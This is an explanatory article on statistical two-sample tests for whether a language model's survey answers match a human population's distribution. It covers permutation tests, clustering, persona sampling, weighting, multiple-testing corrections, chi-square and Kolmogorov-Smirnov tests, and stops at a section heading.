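# Statistical tests for whether a model's responses match a human population

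## The claim of a match and the basic logic of testing it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly sampling the next word or part of a word, so it can give different answers to the same question. Researchers in economics, marketing and urban planning have begun to use these models as cheap stand-ins for survey respondents, and some people who work on AI alignment want models to reflect the spread of opinion among the people they serve. Both groups rely on the claim that a model, if asked a question enough times, will give each answer in about the same proportion as people do. Statisticians have had procedures for checking this kind of claim for more than a century. These are called two-sample tests because they use a sample from each of two sources to judge whether both sources have the same distribution.

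Take a survey question that Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, put to a model: how safe is your local community from crime? Leave out the option of refusing to answer, and suppose that 200 people answer once each while a model answers 200 times, with these (invented) results:

| Answer | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
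| Very safe | 50 | 40 |
| Somewhat safe | 104 | 124 |
| Not too safe | 36 | 30 |
| Not at all safe | 10 | 6 |

The model and the residents have the same most common answer. With the options scored from 1 to 4, their averages are also close, at 2.03 for the residents and 2.01 for the model. These two checks are not enough to establish a match, because a model that answered "somewhat safe" all 200 times would also pass them, with an average of 2.00, while showing none of the residents' disagreement.

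Real models come close to this. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 843 respondents to a US survey experiment on affordable housing. They split the answers into 27 cells by party, housing tenure and survey item. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the smallest root-mean-square error on the cell averages of all eight models, but it gave the same answer every time in at least half of the cells.

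### Matching as equality of shares

A stricter reading of "match" requires the shares themselves to agree, option by option. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call this distributional pluralism. A model has the property, with respect to a reference population, if for a given prompt it is as likely to give each response as that population is. They distinguish it from Overton pluralism, where the model's output covers the whole range of reasonable answers, and from steerable pluralism, where the model faithfully takes on a perspective that someone requests. An Overton-pluralistic reply to the crime question would set out why residents might reasonably feel safe or unsafe, with no regard to how many feel which. A steerable model would answer as a resident of the US northeast when told to. Neither property alone says anything about frequencies,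 so neither calls for the tests described here. (Whether matching frequencies is a good aim is a separate dispute, since a model that matches perfectly also voices harmful opinions as often as people do.)

The definition includes a population, and a claim that leaves the population vague is hard to test. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give an example in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second say yes. A model asked to answer for each group gives 20 percent yes for the first and 80 percent for the second. When the groups are pooled, the people and the model both come out at 50 percent yes, a perfect match, although the model is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

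Cai and colleagues found a milder version in their housing data. They measured how much more support falls among homeowners than among renters when a proposed project moves from two miles away to an eighth of a mile. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B was close to the human respondents overall, at −0.242 points against their −0.285. But its figure for Republicans was −0.044 against −0.335 for the human respondents, and its figure for Independents was −0.500 against −0.326. These errors were in opposite directions, so they partly cancelled. Data can therefore support the claim that a model matches Americans overall while refuting the claim that it matches Americans within each party.

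### The two-sample problem

Let x be a question, or prompt, and y a response. Let P(y | x) be the probability that a randomly chosen member of the population gives response y to x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the model does. For the population, the randomness comes from who is surveyed, even if each person has a settled view, whereas for the model it comes from generating each answer. A run of the model does not represent any particular person, and the claim of a match does not require it to.

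Nobody observes P or Q directly. A researcher has a human reference sample, here 200 draws from P, and a second sample of 200 draws from Q. The two-sample problem is to judge from these draws whether the distributions behind them are the same. The null hypothesis, the statement that the test tries to reject, is

H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every response y,

and the alternative is that they differ for at least one y. For the crime question H₀ says that four probabilities on one side equal four on the other. It does not say that the observed counts agree, and even when H₀ is true they almost never will.

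So far there is one prompt. Most claims about models cover many, and there are several ways to extend the null hypothesis that do not come to the same thing. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, faced this when they tested whether commercial services were really running the language models they advertised. They define a probability π(x) of picking each prompt and state the null hypothesis over pairs of prompt and response:

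H₀: π(x) P(y | x) = π(x) Q(y | x) for every pair.

Since π(x) appears on both sides, this holds only if P and Q agree on every prompt that can come up. Their test statistic estimates the discrepancy at each prompt and averages over prompts. The true discrepancy at a prompt is never negative, so a mismatch on one prompt cannot cancel a mismatch on another.

Pooling the answers to all the questions before comparing the model with people can hide differences on individual questions. If 80 percent of people say yes to one question and 20 percent to a second, and the model has the two percentages reversed, the pooled answers look identical.

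Averaging discrepancies across questions is safer than pooling answers, but it still hides where a mismatch lies. Benchmarks of survey opinions often report only such an average. For example, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) defines its score as the mean distance between the human and model shares over questions and groups. A mean of 0.10 over ten questions could come from a distance of 0.10 on each, or from nine perfect matches and one question where the model never gives an answer that any person gives. Similarly, when a test of equality over all the prompts at once rejects, it means that at least one prompt differs but doesn't identify which.

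### From a statistic to a p-value

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure in four steps. The researcher chooses a significance level α, usually 0.05; computes a test statistic, a number that increases as the two samples differ more; calculates a p-value; and rejects H₀ if the p-value is below α.

Hong and colleagues use a statistic modelled on Pearson's chi-squared. It compares each count with the count expected if both samples came from a common distribution. In the crime example, 228 of the 400 answers are "somewhat safe", so the expected count is 114 in each sample. The actual counts, 104 and 124, each differ from that by 10. Squaring each difference, dividing by the expected count, and adding the results for the two samples gives 100/114 + 100/114 = 1.75. The same calculation for the other three options gives 1.11, 0.55 and 1.00, for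 a total of 4.41.

Is 4.41 a lot? The number itself gives no clue. What settles it is how large the statistic tends to get when H₀ is true, and a permutation test finds this out from the data in hand. If people and model really share one distribution, then the label "human" or "model" on an answer is arbitrary, and any other way of dealing out the labels was just as likely. So:

1. Put all 400 answers in one pool and strip off the labels.
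2. Deal the labels back at random, 200 "human" and 200 "model".
3. Recompute the statistic for this relabelled data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say m = 9,999.
5. Count the relabellings, b of them, whose statistic is at least as large as the original 4.41, and take p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

For these counts, about 22 percent of relabellings give a value of 4.41 or more, so p is about 0.22. This is above 0.05, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis.

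The "+ 1" in the last step keeps the p-value from being zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain that the plain proportion b/m can be zero, which makes no sense because the original labelling is one of the possible arrangements and its statistic always reaches the observed value. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) makes the same point by showing that the plain proportion becomes the corrected formula when the original labelling is added to the random ones.

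Leaving the correction out makes the test reject too often. By Phipson and Smyth's formula, 100 shuffles at a nominal 5 percent level give a false rejection rate of 5.9 percent. That is tolerable for one question but can be disastrous for thousands. In their example, 30,000 tests with 1,000 shuffles each yield about 30 p-values of exactly zero when no real difference exists, and these stay at zero under any adjustment for multiple testing. Hong and colleagues define their p-value as the plain proportion, without the correction. Including it takes no extra work, though with a decent number of shuffles the effect on any one of their questions would be small.

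The permutation test is appealing because it needs no formula for P or Q and works with any statistic. It does need the answers to be independent and identically distributed under H₀, as Phipson and Smyth note, and careless collection can easily break that condition.

People misread p-values so often that the American Statistical Association issued a formal statement about them. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. Here, the statistical model assumes that people's responses and the language model's responses come from the same distribution. The p-value is not the probability that this assumption is true, so a p-value of 0.22 does not mean there is a 22 percent chance that the language model matches the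 population, or a 78 percent chance that it doesn't.

### Two ways to be wrong

A test makes a type I error if it rejects H₀ when H₀ is true, and a type II error if it fails to reject H₀ when H₀ is false. A valid test keeps the probability of a type I error at or below α. The procedure so far does not control the probability of a type II error, which depends on how different P and Q are and on how many answers the researcher has. The power of a test is one minus this probability, which is the chance that the test detects a given real difference.

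The asymmetry suits the usual scientific situation, where a researcher wants to claim a difference and the test limits the risk of claiming one wrongly. It does not suit a claim of a match, because the more serious mistake is then to accept a model that doesn't match the population. That is a type II error, and the significance level does not control how often it happens.

The crime example shows how likely that mistake can be. Suppose the shares in the table are exactly right, so the model answers "somewhat safe" 62 percent of the time and people do 52 percent of the time. A test at the 5 percent level with 200 answers from each side would reject a match about 39 percent of the time. It would therefore usually fail to detect the difference, even though we have assumed the difference is real. With 500 answers from each side, the power rises to about 80 percent.

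A finding of "no significant difference" is weak support for a match, because a study with only 20 respondents would rarely find a significant difference. Liu and Gandy (2026) make the same objection in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*. They build tests whose null hypothesis is that the distributions differ by at least a stated margin, so rejecting it is evidence that the distributions match to within that margin.

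Rejections are easier to interpret, as long as one accounts for the number of tests. Hong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on 498 contentious survey questions, separately for each of many demographic subgroups. If the model had matched a subgroup on every question, testing at the 5 percent level would still have produced about 25 rejections by chance. In every subgroup, tests using the chi-squared-style statistic rejected a match on at least three quarters of the questions, or more than 370, which is too many to attribute to chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations out of date, so the result does not show how a current model would do.

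### Distance and evidence

Much of the work on models and public opinion reports a distance between the human shares and the model's shares without running a test. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest using such a distance to measure distributional pluralism. Three distances are common. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares. In the crime example it is 0.10, so 20 of the model's 200 answers would have to change for the two columns to agree. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures, in bits, how far each distribution lies from the average of the two. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.008 here. Wasserstein distance measures how far answers would have to move along the scale from "very safe" to "not at all safe" for the two distributions to match, which here is 0.12 steps per answer.

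Hong and colleagues object that such distances leave it to personal judgment whether the model is close. The choice of distance measure is partly arbitrary, and Wasserstein distance needs an ordering that many lists of options lack. Even with a chosen measure, a middling value has no obvious meaning without something to compare it with.

A more basic problem is that samples from the same distribution also differ from each other. The total variation between two groups of 200 people drawn from a population with the human shares above will average about 0.06. For two groups of 20, it will average about 0.19, nearly double the 0.10 between people and model in the example. A distance of 0.10 could therefore be a sign of mismatch or of closer agreement than two groups of people usually show, depending only on the number of answers.

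Cai and colleagues handled this by computing a human-to-human baseline, the distance between two samples drawn from the human answers. Their groups had between 57 and 157 respondents each, and the table gives averages over 18 combinations of group and project distance.

| Distance | Human to human | Qwen 2.5 14B to human |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.098 | 0.561 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.009 | 0.249 |
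| Wasserstein | 0.147 | 0.721 |

Against that baseline, a total variation of 0.10 would be unremarkable, but 0.561 is clearly large. Qwen's distance exceeded the baseline in all 18 combinations, on all three measures. This comparison is nearly a test. To complete it, we need the distribution of the distance when H₀ is true, which we can get for any of the three measures, without changing its formula, by using it as the statistic in the permutation procedure above, for example.

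The opposite mistake is to read a p-value as a distance. Keep the shares in the crime example exactly as they are and change only the number of answers (the p-values here use the standard large-sample approximation):

| Answers per side | Total variation | Average for two samples of people | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
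| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 | about 0.000000001 |

The model is equally wrong in every row. Wasserstein and Lazar state the general rule that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough, and a large effect can produce an unimpressive one if the sample is small. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) prefers Jensen-Shannon divergence to a chi-squared statistic because the chi-squared value grows with sample size, which makes it hard to compare across questions.

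A model with p = 0.01 is not necessarily further from the population than a model with p = 0.30, unless both faced the same question with the same number of answers. The same problem affects counts of rejections. When Hong and colleagues score a subgroup by the share of questions on which the test rejects, a subgroup with more respondents will tend to score worse than a smaller one even if the model misses both by the same distance. Readers need the distance and its baseline to know how far off the model is, and the p-value to judge whether sampling noise could have produced that distance.

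All of these calculations start by counting how often each answer occurs, which doesn't work for free text because almost no response occurs twice. The Llama 3 models choose each fragment of text from a vocabulary of 128,256, so there are around 10¹²⁷⁷ possible replies of 250 fragments, and Gao and colleagues point out that a small sample may contain no duplicates at all. Shuffling the labels still works with free text, but the test needs a different statistic, one that scores how similar two texts are.

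## Drawing the two samples so that the p-value is valid

The permutation test assumes that all relabellings are equally likely under the null hypothesis, a condition called exchangeability. This holds for the crime question if each of the 200 residents answered once, independently of the others, and the model started afresh for each of its 200 answers. Most real comparisons are less simple because the same people answer dozens of questions, one simulated person answers the same question many times, or the survey has too few young people.

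### Shuffling respondents instead of answers

Suppose a researcher asks 100 people the same 20 yes-or-no questions about local government, all phrased so that "yes" expresses trust, and compares their overall percentage of yes answers with a model's. The researcher has 2,000 human answers, but a trusting person says yes to most of the questions, so each further answer from the same person adds less information than an answer from a new person would.

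Let σ² be the variance of a single answer and ρ the correlation between two answers by the same person. The average of one person's m answers has variance

(1/m²) × [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first term in the brackets comes from the m individual answers and the second from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of answers. If the answers were independent, the variance would be only σ²/m, so clustering multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The survey statistician Leslie Kish called this factor the design effect. For m = 20 and ρ = 0.3 it is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 2,000 answers determine the average about as precisely as 2,000/6.7, or 299, independent answers would. Asking each person more questions hardly helps, because with 100 people and ρ = 0.3 the equivalent number cannot exceed 100/0.3, or 333.

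Shuffling single answers ignores this clustering and scatters one person's 20 answers across both labels. Trusting and distrustful people then largely cancel out in the shuffled data, which they would not do in two real samples. The shuffled differences are therefore too small, and an ordinary difference looks extreme. If answers cluster this way on both sides, a test at the nominal 5 percent level rejects about 45 percent of the time even when the model matches the population perfectly. If only the human answers cluster, it still rejects about 32 percent of the time.

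The remedy is to shuffle the labels "human" and "model" across whole respondents, real and simulated, so that each respondent's 20 answers stay together under one label.

Toth (2017), in *A Permutation Test on Complex Sample Data*, simulated a case with the same structure, in which all members of a cluster share a label. With 20 clusters, the ordinary permutation test gave misleadingly low p-values. A version that accounted for the clusters had a power of 0.54, close to the 0.562 of a t-test on 20 observations. Toth also used data on 50,762 US households, sampled in 115 clusters, to compare households whose main earner had a college degree with the rest. Average family size was 2.58 with a degree and 2.79 without. The p-value for this difference was 0 when the test ignored the clusters and 0.313 when it accounted for them. The difference in income was significant either way.

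Whole clusters can trade labels only with clusters of the same size (*Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data*, 2018), which is a reason to have simulated respondents answer exactly the questions that people answered. If a study puts each prompt to different people, labels should move only among answers to the same prompt, because people answer different prompts differently for reasons unrelated to the model. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) proves that shuffling within cells like these is valid when the observations in a cell are independent replications.

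Shuffling whole respondents also changes the null hypothesis to one where complete sets of answers, including which answers go together, have the same distribution for the model and the humans. A model can violate this hypothesis even if it matches the human shares on every question. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treat a person's answers to 100 questions as a single point. They measure the distance from each person to the nearest generated respondent and to the nearest other person, then divide the 95th percentile of the first distance by the 95th percentile of the second. A second human sample would give a ratio of about 1. On the World Values Survey, drawing every answer independently from the human shares gave 1.158, and the six language models in their main comparison did worse, at 1.199 to 1.275.

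A researcher who claims only that the shares match can still shuffle whole respondents, using a statistic built from those shares. Equal numbers of human and model respondents work best here, because the shuffled data then mix the two groups' correlation patterns equally. This gives the differences in shares about the right spread in large samples.

### What counts as one draw from the model

For a claim about one fixed prompt, each fresh run of the model is an independent draw from Q(y | x), so 200 runs are 200 observations. This stops being true when the researcher assigns personas, which are descriptions of people for the model to answer as. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) reports a data set of 554,940 synthetic responses, 60 from each of 9,249 personas. Half of the responses (277,470, or 30 per persona) are from GPT-4.1.

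Extra draws from the same persona may add little information. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from individual respondents to the European Social Survey. Rerunning a persona produced only 12 percent of the variation that a persona's attributes leave unexplained among real people. In units of the human answer variance, the persona accounted for 0.617 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.468 with GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.192 for people. If two draws from one persona had a correlation of, say, 0.8, then 30 draws from each of 9,249 personas would be worth about 11,500 independent answers, not 277,470.

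The simplest valid choice is to keep one randomly chosen draw per persona and spend any remaining budget on more personas. Averaging each persona's 30 draws doesn't work for a test of distributions, because an average varies less than one person's single answer. The personas should be a random sample from the population the claim is about. If a researcher writes fifty personas by hand, the results support a claim about little beyond those fifty.

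Temperature, the setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest words, is part of the definition of Q, so lowering it to get steadier answers changes what is being tested. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right ranges evenly from 1/3 to 1, for an average score of 2/3. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, and the average rises to 3/4. Output can still vary at temperature zero, but this variation is no substitute for deliberate random sampling. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different completions because of how the software batched requests.

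Raising the temperature is not a reliable way to recover human variety either. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, tried two temperatures above the default on each of three models. Every increase moved the simulated correlations between questionnaires further from the human ones. A researcher who tunes the temperature to fit the human sample should run the test on different respondents, because a test on the same ones will reject too rarely.

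Rewording a question also creates clusters, because answers to the same version can be correlated. If a researcher writes ten versions and draws 20 answers to each, a correlation of 0.1 within versions gives a design effect of 2.9, so the 200 answers are only as informative as about 69 independent ones. Miller found that clustered standard errors were 1.88 times the naive ones on a mathematics benchmark that repeats each question in several languages, and 3.05 times on a reading benchmark with many questions per passage. Ten versions are also too few for the usual formulas. Didenko and colleagues give about 50 clusters as the customary minimum, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that normal approximations fail on small clustered evaluations even with adjusted standard errors.

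Kumagae and Kaneko avoid this by randomly choosing an instruction format, persona format and question order for each generated respondent. They also shuffle unordered answer options, because models are biased towards certain positions and labels. The format is then part of each random draw, so the respondents stay independent. Randomising the format also changes the claim, which is now about the model's behaviour averaged over formats. If the people all saw a single wording, the researcher needs a reason to think that rewording would not have changed their answers.

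### Weights and error in the human reference

Few surveys are simple random samples. For a survey of 9,750 US adults, Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a margin of sampling error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with about 1.0 for a simple random sample of that size. The ratio of the squared margins implies a design effect near 2, so an estimate from the full sample is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 4,900 people. Much of this kind of loss in precision usually comes from weighting, which counts some people more than others to make the sample better match the population.

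A human sample that needs weighting also breaks exchangeability. Suppose young people are half as common in the sample as in the population, and the model matches the population exactly. The unweighted human answers then have a different distribution from the model's, so a plain shuffle tests the wrong hypothesis. Using the weights in the statistic but shuffling as before does not fix this.

One option is to thin the sample, keeping each respondent with probability proportional to their weight. If the weights are right, the remaining respondents behave like an unweighted sample from the target population, and the ordinary permutation test applies to them. But thinning can shrink the sample a lot. If the largest weight is four times the average, only about a quarter of respondents remain. Toth's method keeps everyone. It multiplies each person's deviation from the weighted average by their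 weight, then shuffles cluster averages between clusters and the remainders within them. In one of his simulations, where the chance of selection depended on the answers, an unweighted test at the 5 percent level rejected a true null hypothesis only 0.4 percent of the time, while the weighted version rejected it 5 percent of the time. So ignoring weights can also make a test reject too rarely, which is the more dangerous error when someone wants to claim a match. For free text, *Distributional Random Forests for Complex Survey Designs* (2025) builds survey weights into maximum mean discrepancy, a distance computed from similarities between responses.

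Weighting does not correct for differences in characteristics that the weights leave out. Pew's cumulative response rate, counting refusals and dropouts at every stage of recruitment, was 3 percent. If participants hold different opinions from nonparticipants of the same age, education and so on, the test compares the model with the panel instead of the public.

Sampling error remains even in a perfect random sample, and Wu and Bodhwani recommend carrying it through the analysis instead of treating each observed percentage as exact. A two-sample test on the individual answers does this automatically. A test that treats a published percentage as exact can reject a model that matches the population. For example, a survey of 200 people might put "somewhat safe" at 52 percent, while a model gives that answer exactly as often as the whole population does. With 10,000 model answers, a 5 percent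 test that treats the 52 percent as exact would reject the model about 78 percent of the time, because the calculation omits the survey's standard error of 3.5 points.

Small human samples also make comparisons less reliable when no formal test is involved. Lee and Wang computed correlations between pairs of psychological questionnaires, both for 40 people at a time and for their full panel of 2,058. Across the pairs, the two sets of human correlations agreed only at r = 0.809. The correlations for Google's Gemma 4 31B agreed with those for the full panel at 0.703, but with those for the 40-person samples at 0.530.

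### When the two samples contain different people

A model that answers correctly for every kind of person can still fail a two-sample test if its personas are mixed in different proportions from the human sample. Suppose 70 percent of renters and 40 percent of homeowners support a housing project, and a model reproduces both figures exactly. The human sample is 30 percent renters, so 49 percent of it supports the project. The researcher generated equal numbers of renter and owner personas, so 55 percent of the model's answers support it. With 2,000 answers per side, the p-value is typically about 0.00015. The test correctly detects that the pooled distributions differ, but the difference comes from the mix of personas, not from how the model answers as a renter or as an owner.

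The mix of groups matters even more if the model exaggerates the differences between them. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that synthetic respondents tend to do this.

A conditional two-sample test checks whether answers have the same distribution in both samples among people with the same characteristics, z. The null hypothesis is P(y | z) = Q(y | z) for every z that occurs. When z takes only a few values, such as renter and owner, the researcher can shuffle labels within each group and add up the groups' statistics.

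With many characteristics, or continuous ones like income, hardly anyone has the same z as anyone else. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2026) proves that if z is continuous, any test that keeps its type I error at or below α under every possible null distribution has power of at most α against every alternative. Such a test does no better than rejecting at random with probability α. Without assumptions, the data cannot rule out that people with slightly different incomes give completely different answers. A useful test therefore requires an assumption, such as that answers change smoothly with z.

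One of their two approaches uses a density ratio,

r(z) = (density of z among the people) / (density of z among the personas),

as a weight on each model answer. In the housing example r is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 for renters and 0.70/0.50 = 1.4 for owners. The weighted model support is 0.5 × 0.6 × 70 + 0.5 × 1.4 × 40 = 49 percent, the same as in the human sample. Lee and colleagues apply the same weighting to trained classifiers and to maximum mean discrepancy.

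The approach needs every kind of person to appear in both populations, since no weight can make up for a group with no personas. It also needs an accurate estimate of r. Lee and colleagues recommend estimating r on one part of the data and testing on another, because reusing the same data biases the result. Very large ratios make the statistic unstable because a few answers then dominate it. Clipping the largest weights helps but leaves some of the imbalance. The plain label shuffle no longer applies to the weighted statistics, so Lee and colleagues obtain p-values from a normal approximation or a form of bootstrap.

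Researchers who study language models have an easier solution because they can choose z, which researchers comparing two groups of people usually can't do. Suchecki and Florès gave each persona the attributes of one actual respondent. The two members of such a pair have the same z, so under the conditional null hypothesis their answers would be just as likely if swapped. The test can therefore swap labels at random within pairs, keeping all of a respondent's answers together. This requires no density ratio, and the impossibility result doesn't apply because it concerns samples whose characteristics are drawn separately. Any survey weight belongs to the pair, so it doesn't change when the labels are swapped.

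This tests a stronger claim than agreement in the population as a whole. The persona has to contain everything that the claim conditions on, and the model's answers for a persona have to vary as much as the answers of people with that profile. With a single answer per persona, a statistic that compares only overall shares can miss a difference in this variation, so the statistic should also use z.

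### Testing many questions and subgroups

With 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, a model that matches the human population on all 20 questions still has a 64 percent chance of at least one rejection. Two common remedies are to control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of making any false rejection, or the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false rejections among all rejections. Controlling the false discovery rate allows a few false rejections if there are many true ones.

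Holm's method controls the family-wise rate. It sorts k p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with α/k, α/(k − 1) and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. It finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most iα/k, and rejects every hypothesis up to that rank. Here are ten invented p-values, one per question, with α = 0.05:

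| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.090 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.300 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.550 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Six questions have p-values below 0.05 before correction. Holm rejects the null hypothesis for two of them, and Benjamini-Hochberg for five. Someone choosing which questions to improve the model on would probably want the five and can tolerate a false positive. Someone about to publish that the model misrepresents people on a particular question has reason to prefer Holm. Holm's guarantee also holds under any dependence between the tests, whereas the standard Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee requires independence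 or certain kinds of positive dependence. This matters here because the same people answer all the questions, and subgroups such as women and Republicans overlap.

The family of tests should include every question and subgroup that the researcher examined. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either correction across all the comparisons it runs, including those a user might prefer to leave out. Testing more questions also requires more shuffles. For the 498 questions that Hong and colleagues tested, Holm's first threshold is about 0.0001. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the null hypothesis could not be rejected for any question, however badly the model did on it.

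Corrections for multiple testing make it harder to reject the hypothesis that a model matches people, so they favour a developer who claims a match. Adding questions on which the model does well makes a mismatch on the other questions harder to detect. A developer could test 500 questions, apply Holm's method, and report no significant mismatch on any of them, even though a single test of all 500 together would easily have rejected the match.

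## Tests for answers chosen from a list

When people and a model pick from the same short list of options, the two samples reduce to two columns of counts. The shuffling procedure works with any statistic computed from those counts, but a statistic that easily detects one kind of difference can be poor at detecting another. Two classical statistics cover most surveys. Pearson's chi-square ignores the order of the options, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic uses it.

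### Chi-square for unordered options

Suppose 200 people and 200 runs of a model say how far they agree with a statement (the counts are invented):

| Answer | People | Model | Expected in each | Contribution to chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 60 | 40 | 50 | 4.00 |
| Agree | 80 | 120 | 100 | 8.00 |
| Disagree | 40 | 36 | 38 | 0.21 |
| Strongly disagree | 20 | 4 | 12 | 10.67 |

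In general, let aⱼ of n people and bⱼ of m model runs choose option j, and let cⱼ = (aⱼ + bⱼ)/(n + m) be the pooled share. The chi-square statistic for homogeneity, meaning sameness of distribution, is

χ² = Σⱼ [(aⱼ − ncⱼ)²/(ncⱼ) + (bⱼ − mcⱼ)²/(mcⱼ)].

If the null hypothesis is true and there are k options, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, because k − 1 of the shares determine the last one. With three degrees of freedom, the average value is 3, and only 5 percent of values exceed 7.81. The statistic for the table is 22.9, with a p-value of about 0.00004, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the responses match.

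Nearly half of the 22.9 comes from "strongly disagree", which received only 24 of the 400 answers. The gap is 8 percentage points, compared with 20 for "agree", but chance rarely produces a gap of that size on such an unpopular option.

With samples of equal size n and observed shares pⱼ and qⱼ, the formula simplifies to χ² = n Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)²/(pⱼ + qⱼ), so for fixed shares the statistic grows in proportion to n. If 20 answers a side showed the same shares, chi-square would be 2.29 and p about 0.5, though the total variation would still be 0.20. Real counts could only approximate these shares, since 2 percent of 20 answers is 0.4 of an answer. The chi-square approximation is doubtful for samples this small. By a common rule of thumb, every cell should have an expected count of at least 5, and here the last option would have 1.2. Shuffling avoids the approximation but can't make up for having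 so few answers.

The same 400 answers have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of only 0.043, which looks like close agreement. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports a similar conflict in a survey of security experts, where the models looked close to the experts by Jensen-Shannon divergence but mostly far from them by a score based on chi-square. For a human-to-human baseline, two samples of 200 people from one population would have an average divergence of about 0.005, so 0.043 is roughly eight times the average from sampling noise alone. One study listed in the review *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) used the divergence as the statistic in a permutation test.

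### Kolmogorov-Smirnov for ordered options

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic compares running totals. Let F(j) be the share of people who chose option j or an earlier one, and G(j) the same share for the model. Then

D = maxⱼ |F(j) − G(j)|.

In the example the running totals are 0.30, 0.70, 0.90 and 1 for people, and 0.20, 0.80, 0.98 and 1 for the model. The largest gap is 0.10. Hong and colleagues give the standard large-sample rule, which is to reject when

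D > √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m)/(nm)).

With 200 answers in each sample and α = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.136, so this test doesn't reject the hypothesis that the two distributions match, although the chi-square test strongly rejected it on the same data.

Part of the reason is that the standard rule assumes continuous measurements, where no two answers are equal. With four options, nearly every answer ties with many others, so the cut-off is too high. For D = 0.10, the usual formula gives p = 0.27, whereas shuffling the labels gives about 0.054.

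The gap between the two running totals also stays small because the model gives too few answers at both ends of the scale and too many at "agree", so its total starts below the people's and then overtakes it. This weakness matters when testing language models, because too little spread in their answers is one of their most common faults.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is better than chi-square at detecting a difference when a model leans consistently in one direction. Suppose people split 50, 50, 50, 50 across the four options and the model splits 34, 42, 58, 66. Chi-square is 6.5, with p about 0.09. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D, is 0.12, and shuffling gives p of about 0.03. The second p-value is lower because D is based on running totals, in which small gaps with the same sign add up.

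If the options have no natural order, D depends on the order in which they are listed. Putting "agree" first in the original example raises D from 0.10 to 0.20, although nobody's answer has changed. That is the maximum, because D never exceeds the total variation, which is 0.20 here. Questions about party or brand therefore need the chi-square test. For ordered questions, it makes sense to run both tests by shuffling and correct for having run two. "Refused" and "don't know" have no place on the scale, so researchers should leave them out of D and compare their shares separately.

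The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also handles numerical answers without binning. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked people and 26 models for the legally reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the number of days that a government may detain an immigrant before removal. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests, they rejected equality on 23 of the 25 questions, but D reached 0.5 on only four of them. D was largest, at 0.78, on the detention question, where the median answer was 10 days for people and 90 for the models. The model sample for each question pooled 20 answers from each of the 26 models, and answers from the same model cluster together, so the p-values are probably too small. The detention result would easily remain significant after a correction for this clustering, but some of the results with D near 0.2 might not.

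### Letter bias and even answers in older models

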